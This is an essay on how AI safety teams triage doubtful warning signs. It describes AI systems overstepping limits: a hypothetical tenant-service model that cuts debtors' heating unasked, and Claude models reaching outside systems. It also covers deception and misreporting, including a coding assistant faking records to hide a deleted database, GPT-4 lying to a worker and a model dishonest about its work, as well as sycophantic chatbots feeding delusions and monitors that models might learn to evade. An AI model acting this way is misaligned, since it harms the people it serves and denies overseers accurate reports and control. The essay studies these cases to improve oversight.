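Researchers also receive letters from people who believe they have awakened a conscious AI. These letters are among the most common false alarms about AI, and most of the writers are sincere. FlowingData's *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (2025) quotes a woman whose partner told her he had made his AI self-aware. He then said that it was teaching him to talk to God, and later that he was God.

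Whether an AI system could be conscious is an open question, and even a thousand transcripts of chatbots claiming to be awake are weak evidence. A chatbot trained on stories about conscious robots would probably make that claim to an eager user whether or not it was true.

The letters may not be independent. The Verge's *How chatbots — and their makers — are enabling AI psychosis* lists a *New York Times* article titled "Why is ChatGPT telling people to email me?" If a chatbot suggests writing to an expert, a sudden increase in letters may show only that a new version suggests it more often.

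Writers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI researchers post, have tried to persuade people that they have not awakened ChatGPT. Argument alone may not work on someone who has spent weeks hearing the opposite from a patient, flattering chatbot. Adler recommends that companies nudge users to end long sessions and start new ones. A researcher could give a correspondent the same advice, and suggest switching off the chatbot's memory first so that it doesn't resume the story. Brooks's experience suggests also trying a different company's chatbot, although it too might agree if the correspondent described the discovery as an established fact.

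A letter that is wrong about the AI can still be a sign of something serious. Stanford HAI's *AI's delusional spirals and what to do about them* lists the mistaken belief that an AI is sentient among the hallmarks of a delusional spiral, along with a chatbot that is affectionate and encourages grand ideas. The person who sent the letter may need help, and the chatbot may be making him worse. If Brooks had written to OpenAI two weeks earlier, his letter would have described a world-changing formula. Every claim in it would have been false, but the letter would still have been evidence of the same fault in ChatGPT that he later reported correctly.

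Nobody knows how many of these writers are ill, or how many became ill because of a chatbot. *On ChatGPT psychosis and LLM sycophancy* argues that the subject has the hallmarks of a moral panic, since some of a product's 122 million daily users will inevitably lose touch with reality. That is a good reason not to draw conclusions from a handful of news stories. Researchers had counted at least 17 reported cases by October 2025, very few compared with the number of users.

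OpenAI's own figures are much larger. Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* cites the company's estimate that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill without chatbots, and some were probably not ill. To find out how much chatbots contribute, researchers would need to compare heavy users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or track the rate as OpenAI changes its models.

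For someone answering a single letter, the figures mainly show that the writer's distress is plausible, even if his story isn't. The partner of the man who thought he was God was right to worry about him, although the man was wrong about his chatbot.

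## What procedure should a safety team follow?

Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure for handling doubtful signs, so a safety team has to build one from evidence about its parts. That evidence supports eight steps:

1. *Record every sign with its raw material.* OpenAI could have checked Allan Brooks's complaint against the conversation itself, and an engineer can rerun a strange reply only if somebody kept the exact prompt.
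2. *Rate source, content and manner separately.* Analysts using the Admiralty Code tend to let the source's grade influence the information's, and the code has no scale for manner.
3. *Make the cheapest check that could settle the matter.* Before Midway, one false message about a water plant told the codebreakers where Japan would attack.
4. *Search for independent cases.* Two refugees who had seen convoys helped analysts find the missiles in Cuba, while Curveball's almost 100 reports all came from one man.
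5. *Apply thresholds fixed in advance, lower for checking than for acting.* Israel's chief of staff reportedly lost influence after the false alarm of May 1973, but a written threshold would have stayed where it was.
6. *Let a dissenter reach someone outside the chain of command.* Shin Bet managers kept an informant's warning to themselves while they waited for more intelligence.
7. *Tell the reporter the outcome.* Microsoft and OpenAI sent replies that missed the point of early complaints, and a specific answer would at least have exposed the misunderstanding.
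8. *Re-examine a sample of dismissed signs.* Most of the suspected drug reactions that five journals published in 1997 never received a detailed evaluation, so nobody knows how many were real.

The case for thresholds and sampling is mostly arithmetic. The case for dissent and feedback is weaker because it relies on a few failures that they might not have prevented.

### A threatening text message

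Suppose a company is testing a model that answers tenants' messages for a letting agency. The model can book repairs and control the heating in the flats. A tester reports that its replies sound threatening, but only in text-message mode, which limits them to 12 words. She can't explain what is wrong with them. The example she remembers is "Be at home on Thursday. A man will come."

The team saves the tenants' messages, the model's full replies, its version and settings, and a log of everything it did with its tools. Engineers need these records to rerun the test, which they can't do from the tester's summary alone. The team also writes down the tester's description before anyone suggests an explanation, because hearing one might change how she remembers the replies.

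These tenants are imaginary, but a complaint about a real conversation would raise a privacy problem. The team could save only the messages around the disputed reply, remove names and set a date for deleting the messages. But a report that looks worthless today may match another one next year, and deletion would prevent the team from comparing them. NASA runs America's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has a good compromise. The pilot's name is on a detachable strip, and analysts return the strip after asking their questions but keep the report.

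Next the team grades the report. The tester is usually reliable, so she gets a B. Her information gets a 6, for "cannot be judged", because she described an impression rather than an event. Her note is calm and the model's replies sound like a gangster film, but the team gives neither fact any weight until it knows whether calm notes or replies like these are more common when something is wrong. In the team's records, 6 of the last 200 vague remarks from testers led to the discovery of a serious fault, so it starts with a 3% probability that this one will too.

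Spending an hour on each of those 200 remarks would take one person about five weeks, which is a reasonable amount of time for finding six serious faults. A company with 200,000 user complaints would need about a hundred people working for a year to do the same. It would have to use software for the first check and have people read the worst cases and a random sample of the rest.

An engineer now runs a quick check. She raises the word limit on replies from 12 to 60 and reruns the same 400 test messages. Two colleagues who don't know which setting produced each reply count the threatening ones, and they find 31 at the old limit and 1 at the new one. With the higher limit, the model has room to explain that the man coming on Thursday is a plumber. The engineer concludes that the lower limit had left too little room for politeness.

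She also searches for similar reports and finds two other testers who called the text messages "bossy". One of them had read the first tester's note, so only the other counts as corroboration. Both complaints fit her explanation.

Tracing reports to their origin also makes a public channel harder to flood, because a thousand copies of one complaint from an online campaign count as one report. A determined person could still send a thousand different complaints to bury a true one. The team could keep a separate queue for people whose past reports proved useful, so that a flood would delay only newcomers. It could also read a random sample of newcomers' reports each day. Other people may use complaints to get an enemy banned, so a complaint should lead the team to check its own records and should never be enough for a ban by itself.

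Some independent cases will be at other companies. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* calls for an early-warning mechanism that assembles weak signals. Such a mechanism might have helped in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI and Roblox each had part of the evidence. But it would also spread suspicions about people who have done nothing wrong, so companies should probably begin by sharing reports about models, which don't raise the same privacy concern.

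### Thresholds fixed in advance

The company wrote down its thresholds before the tester's report arrived. It assumed that each response would prevent a loss of 100 units if the model had a serious fault. The threshold for each response is then *C*/(*C* + 100), where *C* is the loss from responding needlessly.

| Response | Cost if needless | Worth doing above |
|---|---|---|
| An hour's check | 1 | about 1% |
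| Disconnecting one tool for a week | 5 | about 5% |
| Postponing the launch for a month | 50 | about 33% |

The 3% probability of a serious fault justified only an hour's check, in which the model lost its threatening tone at 60 words. The engineer thinks a harmless model would have a 90% chance of doing this. She gives a model with a serious fault only a 20% chance, because she expects a hostile model to sound hostile at any length. The likelihood ratio is therefore 20/90, which lowers the probability of a serious fault to about 0.7%. That is below the threshold for another check, so she closes the case.

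Written thresholds make it harder for a manager to demand more evidence just because a launch is close. But companies sometimes revise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company can have good reasons for changing a threshold, such as learning that the old one measured the wrong thing, but it should give those reasons before it knows whether its next model will cross the new one.

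People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is most useful if a plausible crossing is enough to start the next round of checks, because a company that waits until everyone agrees loses the early warning.

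### Someone outside the chain of command

The tester is not satisfied. Another reply she saved was "Pay on Friday. Your heating returns on Saturday." The word limit could explain why this is blunt, but not why the model connected the heating with the rent. Her manager considers the case closed, but the procedure lets her take it to a senior engineer in another department, whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch and who can order up to a day of extra checks.

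He has someone read the log of the model's actions, which takes ten minutes. Forty of the 400 messages came from tenants who owed rent, and the model had turned down the heating for six of them without being asked. In the 60-word run it had done the same to seven, but there its replies said it would be delighted to restore the heating as soon as the account was up to date, and the scorers had marked those replies as polite.

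The word limit had only made the fault easier to notice. The engineer's check could not have settled the matter, because a model that freezes debtors politely would lose its threatening tone at 60 words about as often as a harmless one. The likelihood ratio was close to 1, so the probability should have stayed at 3%. She had explained most of the threatening replies and assumed that she had explained them all. American analysts made a similar mistake in 1962, when they assumed that anti-aircraft missiles, which accounted for most of the sightings in Cuba, accounted for all of them.

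A cheap check is useful only if its result depends on the danger itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) applies this idea to tests of what models can do, and suggests designing cheap tests so that a model that fails them would almost certainly fail a much more demanding test of the same dangerous ability. That would save a great deal of money, as long as the model performs as well as it can on the cheap test.

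The company disconnects the heating control that afternoon. It also postpones the launch, because a model that withholds heat from people in debt might delay their repairs too.

#### Why official dissenters fail

Israel's devil's-advocate unit had the kind of access the tester needed. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of research in Israeli military intelligence, wrote in 2007 that the unit's memos went directly to the director of military intelligence and the main decision-makers. Any analyst could also write a paper disagreeing with their own department. The unit's head reportedly gave warnings before 7 October 2023, but the army was still unprepared that day.

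One problem is that everyone knows the unit's job is to object. If it would object whether or not the prevailing view was right, its objection has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaders can reasonably ignore it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues found in 2001 that discussion groups had more original ideas when one member really disagreed than when one played devil's advocate. These were laboratory groups, so the result may not apply to generals, but it fits Betts's complaint that official dissent becomes a ritual.

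The tester's objection was different because she believed it and had a particular reply that the official explanation didn't fit. It also led to a check, whereas a memo doesn't require its reader to act. A company could therefore give every employee the right to request an extra check instead of keeping a permanent dissenter. It might limit each person to a few requests a year to protect the senior engineer's time. It should also count how often the checks find something. If 50 in a row find nothing, either people are asking about the wrong cases or the checks have become a ritual too.

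### Answering the reporter and counting the misses

The tester could object only because someone had told her that the case was closed and why. Feedback lets the person who saw a problem correct the person who explained it, and it may well keep people reporting too. The team should now tell her what the log showed. It should also tell the two testers who found the messages bossy that the word limit caused most of what they noticed.

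The team can't always give members of the public such a full answer. Someone who reports another user may learn that the company investigated, but not what it read in that user's conversations. A detailed answer could also teach an attacker how to avoid the monitors. But even a short reply should make clear which problem the team thinks it investigated, so that the person who reported it can correct any misunderstanding.

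Without the tester's objection, the heating fault would have been dismissed as a false alarm. To estimate how many real dangers it has dismissed, a team has to re-examine a random sample of the dismissed signs. Suppose it dismissed 5,000 signs last year and confirmed 150 real dangers. It re-examines 200 of the dismissed signs and finds that two, or 1%, were real. At that rate, about 50 of the 5,000 were real, so the team probably missed about a quarter of the 200 real dangers that people reported to it.

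The estimate is rough. With two real cases in a sample of 200, the true share could easily be as low as 0.1% or as high as 3.6%, which is about 6 to 180 misses. Even if the sample had contained no real cases, there could have been up to about 75 misses. The team can improve the estimate by sampling more heavily from cases that are high-stakes or that staff argued about, then adjusting for the oversampling. The people who re-examine the signs should not know which ones the team dismissed, so the team should mix in some that it took seriously.

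Checking 200 signs at half an hour each would take 100 hours. A team without that much time could start with 50. Its estimate would be very imprecise, but it would at least find out if one in ten of the signs it dismissed pointed to a danger.

#### Misses that leave no report

Reviewing a sample of dismissed warning signs can't reveal a danger that nobody noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

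That list was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

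The wider search was sensible because the first one had depended on an assumption about where to look. Planning for outside review also helped before the reviewers had read anything, since Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing to share transcripts with them. One weakness is that a Claude model did the second review. If it tends to overlook the same things as the models it was reviewing, a larger search won't correct that, so people should read a random sample of the transcripts it cleared.

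In a follow-up letter, Congressman Greg Casar's office asked Anthropic whether the three incidents were the only ones, and whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk. A company can answer the second question properly only if it has kept a record of the warnings it dismissed.

Sometimes no warning sign appears because no monitor is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap from May 2025 to April 2026, when the filters produced no flags from those chats for reviewers to assess. To find gaps like this, a team can test every route into the system with harmless messages that should set off an alarm, and check whether they do.

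### Existing schemes

The most detailed public scheme for warning signs about AI is in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. The scheme adapts a method that American intelligence used in the Cold War to watch for missile launches and troop movements. The paper defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system has departed so far from its limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results.

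They distinguish an *indicator*, a behaviour to watch for, from an *indication*, which is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Their seven indicators are:

- *Scheming*: covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned.
- *Manipulation*: finding and exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight.
- *Deception*: systematically giving people false beliefs.
- *Self-preserving behaviour*: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
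- *Unauthorised resource acquisition*: obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond what the system is allowed.
- *Goal misgeneralisation*: competently pursuing the wrong goal, which had looked like the right one in training.
- *Model and behaviour drift*: gradually becoming less aligned over time.

The indications then determine a warning level:

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
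| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators together, or behaviour that is becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
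| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and the harm is on a large scale |

A case moves up a level when the behaviour spreads from the laboratory to real use, happens more often, combines several indicators, involves concealment or does harm. These criteria are reasonable, but they don't always point to the same level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025 and created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion. They link such behaviour to deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case therefore combines three indicators with concealment and harm, as at level 4, but it was an isolated incident, as at level 2. The scheme doesn't make clear whether a case has to meet all of a level's conditions or only some.

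The framework's bigger gap is in how it treats doubtful reports. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili notes that people often dismiss worrying behaviour in real use as "glitches", but the framework doesn't explain how to tell a glitch from an indication. It has no grades for sources, no probabilities and no rule for how much checking a report needs before it counts as documented.

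One of the framework's own examples has this problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues present GPT-4's lie to a TaskRabbit worker as the model's independent choice, without mentioning that a researcher helped it. GPT-4 did lie, but a reader who knew about the help would consider the lie weaker evidence of what the model would do by itself.

METR uses a different scheme for incidents with AI agents. In a June progress report, METR (2026) rates each incident separately on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and on how deceptive it was. Separate ratings are useful in a case like that of the model that turned down tenants' heating, which went far beyond its instructions but told the tenants exactly what it was doing.

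| Scheme | The tester's first report | After someone reads the log |
|---|---|---|
| Admiralty Code | B6: usually reliable source, truth unknown | B1: confirmed |
| IST's levels | No level, because nothing is documented | Level 1, because it happened in a test |
| METR's scales | No rating | High overreach, low deceptiveness |

Only the Admiralty Code is useful before the check, and the team couldn't use it to decide what to do next. The IST scale is better suited to explaining confirmed cases to politicians, which was one of its purposes. It is a poor guide to urgency inside a company, because level 1 covers every fault that appears only in tests, however serious. The letting agency's case would be level 1 even if its model were a week from launch.

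### Costly responses

Disconnecting a heating control is a much smaller step than cancelling a product. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reports that the model was more capable than its predecessors but did worse than the previous one in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Both Zeff and Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, report OpenAI's explanation that the model had narrowly missed the company's safety standard.

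The Astra decision is a welcome contrast with April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o although some testers felt uneasy about it. But OpenAI had no test for the problem in 2025, whereas in 2026 it had poor results on alignment tests. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch over measurements, but weak evidence that it would do so over a hunch. OpenAI also gave up less than it first appeared to, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The length of the delay matters less than whether that model met the same standard.

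Companies can also pause part of their work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in some of the riskier simulated tasks it uses to train unreleased models. During the pause, the company built a monitor for these tasks and took care not to give models an incentive to evade it, since penalising a model whenever the monitor caught it might make the model better at hiding. Most of the training has resumed, but some tasks must wait until a person has reviewed them.

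### Persuading people who can't see the evidence

A company that acts on a warning, or decides not to, may have to convince outsiders that it was right. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low, up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They read the internal version of the report, which included examples Anthropic had withheld from the public.

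Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version could therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

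METR's review was fairly light, since it relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could also have blocked the review's publication or removed any part of it. It did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but readers can't easily tell how often a company with a veto will tolerate criticism without knowing about the reviews it has blocked.

Rival companies have the opposite worry, that a warning may be exaggerated to slow them down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, analyses this with a mathematical model of two competing labs. Each lab has a private warning system and must decide whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other lab.

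In the model, the labs can get stuck with thresholds that are too high because each fears losing its place in the race. Even a compelling warning then does not get them to act together. The model also shows that a lab can undermine trust by disclosing only the evidence that makes a danger look worse. A warning is most credible to a rival that is close to being able to verify it.

A two-lab model leaves out much of the real race, including governments and the many other companies. But the fear of falling behind is real. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejects a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Someone who holds that view has a motive to doubt any warning that would justify a pause.

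Showing rivals all the evidence would increase trust, but it could also help them build more powerful models. Anthropic faced this problem when METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did not want to reveal confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. A rival then has to trust METR, which is easier than trusting a competitor but harder than checking the evidence itself. Even people who saw the evidence were unsure what it showed, because much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

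Warnings about how a model behaves are often easier to share than warnings about how fast a company's research is going. The company with the letting-agency model could publish its 400 test messages and the number of times the model turned down the heating. It should also include the harmless replies, so that nobody suspects it of choosing the worst ones. Other developers could then run the messages on their own models the same afternoon, without learning anything about how the company trained its model.
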